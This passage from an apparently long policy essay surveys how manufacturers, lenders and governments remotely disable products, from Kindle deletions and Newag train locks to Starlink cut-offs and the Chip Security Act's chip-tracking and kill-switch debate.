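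A refund did not cover everything customers lost. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student, had made extensive notes on *1984*. The notes survived in a separate file, but a note such as "remember this paragraph for your thesis" was useless without the paragraph, as he pointed out in his lawsuit, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights from the '1984' lawsuit against Amazon* (2009). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised a week after the deletion. The company later offered customers $30 or a new copy of the book with their original notes, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Tries to Make Amends for Deletion of 1984 with Warm Words*.

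Amazon settled the lawsuit that autumn for $150,000. According to settlement documents, fewer than 2,000 Kindles were affected. Amazon promised not to delete books again unless a court or regulator ordered it, the book contained malicious code, the customer agreed, or the customer had not paid. A complaint about rights would therefore no longer be enough on its own. In February 2025, however, Amazon withdrew an option that had let readers download their books to a computer and so keep a copy that Amazon could not delete.

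Early versions of Sony's PlayStation 3 games console had a feature called Other OS, which let owners run Linux and use the console as an ordinary computer. Sony removed the feature in an April 2010 firmware update, citing security reasons, according to Fortune (2016). Owners could refuse the update, but then they could no longer use Sony's online gaming network. They learned of the change from an announcement on Sony's website, and a group of them called that announcement surreptitious in a lawsuit, according to *Sony Might Owe You Money, Here's Why*.

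The lawsuit took more than seven years and got owners some money, but Sony never restored the feature. A district court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived the false-advertising claims in January 2014. In June 2016 Sony agreed to pay $55 to each owner who could prove they had used Linux on the console and $9 to some others, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group. The court did not give that deal final approval, and Tassin (2017) reports that a revised settlement of $3.75 million replaced it.

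Tesla removed features from a car it had already sold. In November 2019, a dealer bought a 2017 Model S from Tesla at auction. The window sticker listed two driver-assistance packages that together cost $8,000. Three days after the sale, Tesla audited the car remotely and marked both packages for removal, and a software update in December deleted them. Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* reports that the next owner, Alec, bought the car on 20 December expecting both packages.

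The dealer says he had used the self-driving feature until it disappeared after an update. He and Alec assumed this was a bug that the next update would fix. When Alec asked, Tesla's customer support replied that the car was "incorrectly configured" with features he had not paid for. midian182's *Tesla remotely removes autopilot features from used Model S* reports that Tesla restored the features by 14 February 2020, about a week after the story spread, and blamed a "miscommunication". The dealer also claimed that Tesla had removed a performance package from his father-in-law's car 60 days after purchase.

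A resold DNA synthesiser could cause the same kind of dispute. Its new owner might have a receipt and a working machine but be unable to see that the authority's records list it as stolen or unapproved. Buyers would need a way to check those records before paying.

### Inverters outside their sales territory

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in some American homes and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November. Deye also supplies hardware and software to Sol-Ark, an American brand. BornCity first reported that the shutdown affected inverters sold by Sol-Ark, but later added a correction that it had affected none of them. The disabled inverters were Deye-branded and had reached American homes through other sellers.

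EG4 Electronics (2024), which also sells inverters in the United States, pointed out that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Deye told the German news site heise online that its contracts barred distributors from selling these products in the United States because they lacked UL certification, which shows that equipment meets American safety standards. Safety and exclusivity may both have been motives, since the same contract term can keep out uncertified equipment and protect a distributor from competition.

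Deye also denied that anyone had switched the inverters off remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and automatically displays the message if the check fails. But these inverters had worked until November, so something must have changed, perhaps the software, a list of approved devices or a date built into the check. Someone at Deye or one of its partners probably made that change, even if nobody sent a shutdown command to a particular house.

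The households had trouble finding anyone to help. Deye said it could not support customers in a country where it did not sell inverters, and referred them to their vendors. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions, but offered affected households "a possible solution". Meanwhile, a home with no grid connection could be without power.

### Trains that locked in a rival's workshop

Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. Four years later the operator invited bids to overhaul them, and Newag lost to an independent workshop called SPS. The trains would not start after SPS had worked on them, and in 2022 SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why. They concluded that the trains' software contained deliberate locks.

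The earliest lock seems to have disabled any train that stood still for more than ten days, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. The contract gave SPS 60 working days to overhaul each train, so a train in its workshop was very likely to stand still that long. Newag blamed SPS's work for the failures. Then two more trains, which SPS's mechanics had never touched, failed in the same way while waiting for space at SPS.

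Newag got those two running again. The researchers examined them afterwards and found that the limit was 21 days and that the software also checked the train's GPS position against the locations of known workshops. One batch of trains shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers. A company based in that town had also bid for the overhaul.

Another train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December every year and unlocked itself at the start of the following month. Woźniak notes in *Newag admits* that the November date matched an overhaul that an independent workshop had planned for 2021.

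The researchers unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings rather than the program, because a modified program would have needed a new safety certification before the train could legally run. They therefore could not fix the train whose lock depended on the date. An authority for certified devices would face the same problem if it approved software with a hidden lock, because the rule against tampering with the software would also stop owners from removing the lock.

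Newag denies that it built any locks. The company says in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns damage its reputation. It adds that neither the operator nor SPS ever bought a licence for the control software, and that outsiders who interfere with it endanger passengers. The researchers suggest that Newag had a financial incentive. One of them told iFixit, which campaigns for the right to repair, that Newag used to charge about €25,000 to unlock a train.

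The evidence that the locks existed is strong. Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' analysis credible, and the failures of two trains before they reached SPS are hard to explain without the locks. Newag has suggested that competitors or the researchers tampered with the software, although, as Woźniak points out, it states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. The technical analysis alone cannot establish who ordered the locks.

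According to Newag, the Polish competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a contract dispute. After the Polish press reported the researchers' findings in December 2023, competition and law-enforcement authorities took up the case, according to Rollingstock World. In March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began to audit a contract for 17 Newag trains, as it announced in *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

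Newag is also suing SPS and three of the researchers in two courts, for a total of about 11.6 million zlotys, or just over $3 million. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the time the trains stood idle, according to Rollingstock World. A main question is whether the researchers were allowed to decompile the software, or translate it back into a form people can read. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if the correction disables a function. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no errors, since they changed only settings, and that the operator never lawfully held the software.

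iFixit reports that three more trains locked around the middle of 2025, and that Newag at first refused to unlock them but then gave in.

Nintendo was more open about its power to disable consoles. In May 2025 it changed its American user agreement to say it could make a console permanently unusable if the owner broke rules against piracy and modification. Within weeks of the Switch 2's release that June, people who had used cartridges that can load copied games reported that Nintendo had banned their consoles from its online services. The consoles could still play ordinary game cards. Because the ban applied to the console, it also affected some people who bought banned consoles second-hand. At least one player got Nintendo to lift a ban by showing proof that he had bought his games used.

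### Dangerous, stolen and unpaid-for products

Makers also have good reasons to disable products, most clearly when a product is dangerous. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because batteries were catching fire, including those in replacement phones that were supposed to be safe. By December customers had returned more than 93% of the roughly 1.9 million phones sold in the United States, which left up to 130,000 in use. Samsung announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging.

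Samsung did not have to distinguish good devices from bad ones, because every phone of that model could catch fire. The mobile operator Verizon refused to distribute the update until January, arguing that customers travelling over the holidays might be unable to call for help in an emergency.

Makers also commonly disable products to deter theft. In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from reactivating a locked iPhone without the owner's password. New York's attorney general reported that robberies involving Apple products in New York City fell 19% in the first five months of 2014, compared with the same months of 2013. Robberies involving Samsung phones, which did not yet have a similar lock, rose by more than 40%.

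That difference suggests the lock had an effect, because a general fall in crime should have reduced thefts of both brands. But the size of the effect is unclear from these figures. Samsung phones were becoming more popular, and if thieves switched brands, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting thefts to other people. The comparison also covers only a few months in one city.

Locks have not made phone theft unprofitable either. London police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 64,000 the year before, even though nearly all modern phones have a lock. Thieves can snatch a phone while it is unlocked or sell it for parts abroad. The police have asked Apple and Google to block stolen phones from their online services worldwide. Apple has warned that criminals might report phones as stolen to get honest people's devices blocked.

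The locks may also prevent refurbishers from reselling phones that were never stolen, if a previous owner forgot to turn the lock off. According to iFixit's *Consumer Rights*, refurbishers complain that locks are turning millions of usable phones into waste.

Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014 that require anti-theft functions on smartphones. California's law applies to phones made in or after July 2015. During setup, the phone must offer a lock that can disable it, and the lock must survive a factory reset. A locked phone must still be able to call emergency services. The manufacturer has to provide the lock, but the owner can decline it or turn it off later. A dishonest owner of a DNA synthesiser would turn off a lock that worked this way.

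Lenders disable products to make borrowers pay. *Digital Collateral*, by Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram, describes an experiment in Uganda that tested how well this works. Households with a solar power system took out loans for school fees, and for some of them the lender could lock the system if they missed payments. The possibility of a lock reduced defaults by 19 percentage points, and school enrolment rose among families offered loans. So the power to disable can help borrowers too, if it persuades lenders to make loans they would otherwise refuse.

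### Warnings before a car will not start

American car lenders use a similar device called a starter interrupt, which is wired into the ignition and prevents the engine from starting when the lender sends a command. Some older models work more like a licence, because the driver has to enter a new code after each payment. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported that about two million American cars had starter interrupts. It described a Las Vegas mother who was three days late with a payment and whose van would not start when her daughter needed to go to an emergency room.

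The California Legislature's *AB 1447* (2012) covers "buy-here-pay-here" dealers, who sell used cars and lend customers the money to buy them. The legislature found that these dealers often used starter interrupts to make repossession easier and that customers had too little protection. The original rules required dealers to give at least 48 hours' warning before disabling a car. The California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) amended those rules.

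The current law, as published by FindLaw, has four main requirements:

- The dealer must tell the buyer in writing, at the time of sale, that the car has a starter interrupt.
- The buyer must be told to expect a first warning five days before the dealer disables the car if payments are weekly, and ten days before if they are not.
- A final warning comes at least 48 hours before, and the buyer can choose how to receive warnings from the methods available.
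- In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start the car for at least 24 hours after the dealer first disables it.

A dealer who breaks these rules commits a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,000 for each violation. A dealer who sends the first warning on the day a customer misses a monthly payment can disable the car ten days later at the earliest, and the customer can still use it in an emergency on the 11th day. Under these rules, the Las Vegas mother would probably have reached the hospital.

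Warnings do not help if the lender's records are wrong. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the loan servicer USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars thousands of times, including cars of borrowers who were not in default. Disabling a car took no physical effort, so one faulty procedure could affect thousands of people. Someone repossessing cars with a tow truck would probably notice a mistake on that scale sooner.

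Ten days' warning gives a borrower time to find the money or arrange another way to get to work, but giving the user of a DNA synthesiser the same warning would carry the same risk as a ten-day grace period. The emergency start is easier to adapt because it allows the person at the machine a short, limited use without delaying every revocation.

Lenders have more freedom with business equipment. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs commercial transactions in nearly every state, allows a lender to make equipment unusable after a default without going to court first, as long as there is no breach of the peace. A bank that financed a farmer's tractor could therefore have a legal basis to disable it at harvest time if the farmer defaulted.

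### When a software supplier pulls the plug

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is a model law for software contracts that only Virginia and Maryland have adopted. Its drafters disagreed strongly over "electronic self-help", in which a supplier disables a customer's software during a dispute without asking a court. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, American law previously allowed this after a breach of contract. UCITA added conditions, including the customer's consent to a contract term allowing it, 15 days' notice and court review.

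Virginia's version bans electronic self-help in mass-market transactions. In other deals, the customer must agree separately to the term that permits it, according to the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2006). Even then, a supplier may not use it if it has reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety. For example, a supplier in a billing dispute with a hospital could not use self-help to switch off the software that runs the hospital's ventilators.

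The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, has published a sceptical analysis of the 15-day period. In that time, the notice has to reach the right lawyer, who must understand the dispute, hire local counsel and get a hearing and a ruling. Some courts cannot schedule a hearing that quickly. If the supplier gave no notice, the customer may be able to recover the resulting losses, but only after the software has stopped.

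UCITA, as enacted in Virginia, treats kill commands and expiring licences differently. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* allows an "automatic restraint", a program or device meant to prevent use that the contract or the law forbids. A supplier who wants to shut software off because of a breach must follow the stricter rules on self-help. Those rules do not apply to a limit that operates automatically whether or not there has been a breach, or to a refusal to reverse its effect.

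A supplier in a dispute with a business customer would have to give 15 days' notice before sending a kill command. If the software instead has a 30-day licence that ends automatically, the supplier may be able to let it expire and decline to issue another. The software stops either way, but the customer has less legal protection when the licence expires. This gives suppliers a reason to prefer expiring licences besides the risk that thieves will block a kill command.

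UCITA excludes most software built into ordinary goods such as cars. Even in Virginia, its ban on self-help in mass-market transactions would not have covered the Impuls trains, because a railway buying a fleet is not a mass-market customer.

### Consumer rules for connected products

The United States has no general federal law on remote disabling. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a feature to sell a product and then removing that feature, but it decides which cases to bring. Since January 2025, California has limited how sellers of digital goods such as e-books and games can use the word "buy". A seller that can later withdraw access generally has to tell customers that they are getting a licence, but the law does not stop it from withdrawing that access.

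EU consumers have more specific rights. The EU's directive on the sale of goods makes a seller responsible for at least two years if a product, including its software, does not match the contract. The claim is against the seller, though, and a shop that sold a console may have had no part in the manufacturer's decision to remove a function.

A separate directive covers digital content and services that are not built into goods. If a company changes a service in a way that makes it noticeably worse, it must generally warn the consumer in advance and let them cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel would suit a music subscriber but is less useful to someone who has spent years building up a collection.

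Since 31 July 2026 an EU directive on repair has also barred manufacturers from using software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property. The rule covers a list of consumer products that includes washing machines and phones but not trains, so it would not apply to the locks the researchers described on the Impuls trains. Manufacturers of the listed products might invoke the exception with arguments like Newag's about safety and copyright.

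### What would bind a public authority

Few of these rules would restrain a government body that revoked a device's permission on safety grounds.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Would it bind a public safety authority? |
|---|---|---|
| California's starter-interrupt law | Dealers who lend to their own customers | No |
| Uniform Commercial Code on defaults | Lenders with a claim on the equipment | No |
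| UCITA in Virginia | Parties to software contracts | Not when it acts as a regulator |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Businesses | No |
| EU directives on sales, digital content and repair | Sellers, suppliers and manufacturers | Not when it acts as a regulator |
| California's phone kill-switch law | Phone makers and sellers, with one rule for government agencies | Partly |
| US constitutional right to due process | Federal, state and local government | Yes |
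| US Administrative Procedure Act | Federal agencies | Yes |

Under California's phone law, government agencies generally must get a court order before using the lock it requires on phones to cut off someone's communications. If lives are in immediate danger, an agency can act without an order but must apply for one within six hours. This is one of the few laws that set a procedure for a government to disable consumer devices remotely.

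In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution normally requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property, even if they have not finished paying for it. Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo on instalments. After she stopped paying, a sheriff's officer seized them at the seller's request without a hearing.

The government can act faster to protect the public. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) the court allowed Massachusetts to suspend the driving licences of people who refused a breath test without a prior hearing, because they could get one promptly afterwards. An authority could probably defend immediately stopping a dangerous synthesiser in the same way. Stopping a million machines at once would be harder to justify if their owners then had to wait months for hearings.

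These protections apply only to actions by the government. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), a warehouse threatened to sell a woman's stored belongings over unpaid charges. The court held that she had no due-process claim because no public official took part. If a regulator ordered a private licence service to stop a university's synthesiser, the university could probably invoke the Constitution against the regulator. If the service stopped the machine on its own initiative over an unpaid bill, the university would have to rely on its contract and commercial law.

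Federal law also treats expiring licences almost the opposite way to UCITA. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually give written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public safety requires otherwise. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides. So if a federal authority issued 30-day licences for AI chips, the chips might stop while their owners still had legal permission to run them. If an owner applied on the first day and the authority took 40 days to decide, the chip would stop ten days before the decision. Congress could avoid this by writing a different rule into the law that created the authority, or the authority could issue temporary signed licences until it decided.

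## Disabling devices across borders

Foreign owners outside the United States generally cannot invoke the constitutional protections that bind an American authority. If such an authority stopped a DNA synthesiser in Kyiv, the university that owned it would have to rely on its contract and its own government. Ukraine has been in a similar position with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX reportedly cut the service during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, and in 2026 it cut off Russian troops at Ukraine's request.

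### Starlink against Ukraine and for it

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered a shutdown of its Starlink service in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region. Musk gave the order to a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Staff then deactivated at least 100 terminals, and parts of Donetsk province, further east, also lost service, according to ARISE News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown*. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to coordinate. One military official blamed the shutdown for a failed attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson city. Ukraine retook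 the city and the rest of the region west of the Dnipro by 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

A SpaceX spokesperson disputed the report's accuracy but did not identify any errors. Musk had written four months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters' sources are anonymous and nobody has published the order, so the shutdown is likely but not proven. The shutdown is separate from a better-known dispute over Crimea, where Musk has acknowledged refusing to switch Starlink on for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. The Kherson order, if the sources are right, cut off service to soldiers who were already relying on it in battle.

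By 2026 both Ukrainian and Russian troops were using Starlink. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military had hundreds of thousands of terminals, while Russia had imported others through third countries and registered them to front men. In late 2025 Russian forces began attaching terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

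SpaceX first introduced a speed limit that disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. A speed limit doesn't require a list of users, but it also affects Ukrainian drones and passengers on fast trains. SpaceX then introduced an allow-list. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a military communications platform, and civilians used a government portal called Diia. On 5 February SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals in Ukraine.

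Most accounts of the effect come from the warring parties. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called it a "disaster" for Russia and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff more cautiously reported fewer attacks in some places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that friendly fire had killed 12 Russian soldiers after they lost communications, but TWZ could not verify this (*Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*).

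Russian sources also described serious trouble. The Moscow politician Andrey Medvedev called it a "hellish mess", and pro-war bloggers complained that their side had no comparable system. These admissions are more persuasive than Ukraine's claims because they embarrass the people who made them, although the bloggers may also have wanted to shame the army into buying better equipment.

The cut-off seems to have disrupted Russian forces without causing a collapse. In the same week, they captured several villages southeast of Sloviansk and the town of Shakhove, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. By 9 February, four days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov himself said that Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. Two weeks later, Kolomychenko judged that Russian units would suffer "inconvenience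 and inefficiency", since they still had radios and fibre-optic cables.

The allow-list also cut off some Ukrainians. A soldier told Politico that unregistered Ukrainian military terminals had lost service in some places. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, advised people who had applied but were still offline to wait, because the list was updated only once a day. Beskrestnov said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time and that the cut-off caused no serious problems. Many people could still have lost service. If Ukraine had 200,000 terminals and registered 99% of them, 2,000 would have stopped working.

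Registration can also admit people it is meant to exclude. Kolomychenko reports attempts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register terminals for Russian troops, and one investigator thought soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number. An authority with an allow-list of DNA synthesisers would also have to watch for people registering machines on behalf of others and for altered serial numbers.

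Ukraine had more say in 2026 than in 2022, because its government decided which terminals went on the list. But SpaceX still controlled the satellites, and nothing in the arrangement stopped it from ignoring the list or cutting everyone off.

### Switches that nobody is known to have used

SpaceX's 2026 cut-off is a proven use of remote disabling. In other disputes, buyers have worried about a foreign supplier's actual or possible power to disable devices, but there is no sign that the supplier has used it.

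In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, drove two electric buses into a mine to test their communications away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other an older bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could update software and run diagnostics on its bus over the mobile network, with access to the systems that control the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable, but it could not drive it remotely. The VDL bus did not accept software updates over the air.

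Nobody has reported Yutong stopping a bus this way, and the company says it uses the connection for maintenance and follows local law. Any manufacturer, Chinese or not, that can change the software controlling a vehicle's power supply can probably stop the vehicle, even if it built the connection only to fix bugs.

The evidence about chipmaking machines in Taiwan is thinner. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced machines if China invaded the island. This case differs from the buses because TSMC, which owns the machines, apparently wants the switch. It would be meant to keep an invader from using the factories, much as a lock kept soldiers from using the harvesters they took from Melitopol. An invader could try to block the command by cutting the factory's network connection, but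 the machines need such frequent maintenance that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

The F-35, an American fighter jet that many allied countries fly, may have no kill switch. Europeans began to worry about one in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the jet was not remote-controlled. No public evidence contradicts them. However, foreign air forces depend on the United States for spare parts, software and the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. If the United States withheld all of these, the jets could still take off the next day, but they would gradually become harder to repair and more vulnerable to new threats.

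### Why an unused switch still matters to buyers

A buyer has to consider what the supplier might do over a machine's whole life, which may be 15 years for a bus and 40 for a fighter jet. The supplier's current promises cover only part of that risk, because its owners, its government or its country's alliances could change.

Suppose a city is buying 100 buses for $50 million, and buses that nobody can stop remotely would cost $5 million more. If losing the whole fleet during a crisis would cost the city $100 million, the more expensive buses are worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 5%. Most cities would probably judge the risk to be lower. But if $50,000 of equipment to control the cheaper buses' connection could protect them, it would be worth buying when the chance is above 0.05%. Ruter made a similar choice when it kept its Chinese buses, began work on firewalls and announced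 stricter security requirements for future purchases.

A supplier also has a strong reason not to use its switch, because customers everywhere would learn of it and many would buy elsewhere. This protects customers fairly well against a shutdown over a minor dispute. The protection is much weaker in a war, when the supplier's government may care little about future sales and may give the supplier no choice. An army or a city is also likely to need its machines most during a war.

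The power to disable devices can be useful to its holder even if it is never used. A government that depends on a foreign supplier may make concessions in a trade dispute because it fears a shutdown, even if no one has explicitly threatened one. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, so the power may have had an effect even where there are no known shutdowns.

Fear that a supplier could remotely disable a weapon is hard to separate from a buyer's other motives. In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister questioned a future purchase of F-35s because American policy had become unpredictable. Canada, which was also in a trade war with the United States, ordered a review of its F-35 purchase. Both governments might have hesitated even without rumours of a kill switch.

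### China's questions to Nvidia

AI chips are now the main subject of this argument. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale in China under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

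Nvidia answered within a week that its chips had no such features and should not have them. Its slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a weakness that hackers could find and use, and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders do use a similar device, the starter interrupt. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that, for Nvidia, worries about backdoors and tracking are both about whether foreign customers trust it.

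Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. But a Chinese customer cannot easily check the denial, and even if it is true, it doesn't rule out a kill switch being added later. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, and Petrie's 2024 design would add licences to existing chips through a firmware update. An owner could refuse the update, but would then also miss security fixes.

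In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Suspicion that the chip had a kill switch may have cost Nvidia sales. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare serves that aim whether or not the regulator believed the switch existed.

### Checking where a chip is

The American proposal that worried the Chinese regulator was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It is meant to catch smugglers, who typically import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024.

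O'Gara and colleagues describe the best-known method for locating a chip, in which a server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Researchers at IAPS, an American think tank, estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the value of the smuggled chips.

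A location check can disable chips only if someone connects its result to a switch or a licence.

| Arrangement | If the chip is in a forbidden country | If the chip does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location check alone | Someone investigates; the chip keeps running | Someone investigates; the chip keeps running |
| Geofence, a rule in the chip that limits where it works | The chip stops or loses functions | The designers have to choose whether it fails open or closed |
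| Licence that requires a recent location check | The chip stops when its current licence runs out | The chip stops when its current licence runs out |

The bill follows the first row. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. If a company still could not confirm a chip's location after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, it might have to report the chip. A broken connection would therefore lead to paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but the data centre could keep working.

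Instead of signals, the bill would also let the department accept inspections, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. The bill would be easier to evade than a licence system, but much less likely to stop honest owners from using their chips.

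### What the bill does about kill switches

Early versions of the Chip Security Act came closer to requiring a way to disable chips. The House version, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have had the Commerce Department study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and develop requirements if it found a suitable mechanism. The Senate bill also called for a study of such methods. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch. Since the same chips also go to hospitals and infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, an attacker who learned to use the switch could disable those too. The concern was reasonable because the study in the House version could lead to requirements, although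 a kill switch is a lot to infer from an order for a study.

The June 2026 version drops the phrase about modifying functionality. It also adds that nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This means the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid one either. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as an explicit prohibition on kill switches.

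The difference could matter later, because the Act would leave the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact and let the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study. That study would include any methods the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A Secretary who wanted a kill switch might argue that these powers allow the Secretary to require one, and a manufacturer would answer that the clause shows Congress did not want one. Congress could settle this dispute by writing that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch.

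### Objections to tracking, and the answers

Industry groups have objected to tracking as well as to disabling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters point to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that software for checking locations is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The prototypes are good evidence that the method works on a few chips, but weaker evidence of how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce.

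Some data centres also keep their chips disconnected from outside networks, so no server could time a reply from them. Supporters say these sites could use inspections or a company's statements instead. This solves the practical problem, but the most isolated chips would then have the least automatic supervision.

On privacy, CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering, and that chip operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use. The June 2026 text gives the government more access than this. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply the information. An authority that later gained the ability to disable chips remotely could use this record to choose which ones to disable.

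Opponents fear that foreign customers will abandon tracked American chips for untracked Chinese ones, while supporters expect the US government to allow more exports if it can tell where the chips end up. Both effects could occur in different countries. Buyers who can get American chips only if they are tracked will probably accept tracking, but those who can already buy them freely have a reason to look elsewhere. In 2025 Transformer considered Huawei's chips too far behind to be an easy substitute, but the American lead may not last as long as the law.

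The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In July senators had moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). This was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December senior House Republicans had published a defence bill that would make companies track chips to prevent smuggling (CFi.CN, 2026, *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月*, "US defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia Blackwell chips for 18 months"), but Congress had yet to vote on it.

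### Whether other countries would accept a switch

A law that let an authority disable chips abroad would meet stronger resistance than one that only let it track them. In a 2024 review of how governments might use AI hardware to regulate AI, Sastry, Heim and colleagues share Ansari's worry about abuse and warn that such controls could also concentrate power.

The Kherson order is a reason to take the risk of abuse seriously. If Reuters' sources are right, one executive changed the course of a battle by speaking to one engineer, without a hearing or a public explanation. A government agency would have more procedures, but it would also have more reasons to use a switch against foreigners. It might first disable stolen chips, then those of a company under sanctions, and later use the same equipment to threaten a whole country's data centres during a trade dispute.

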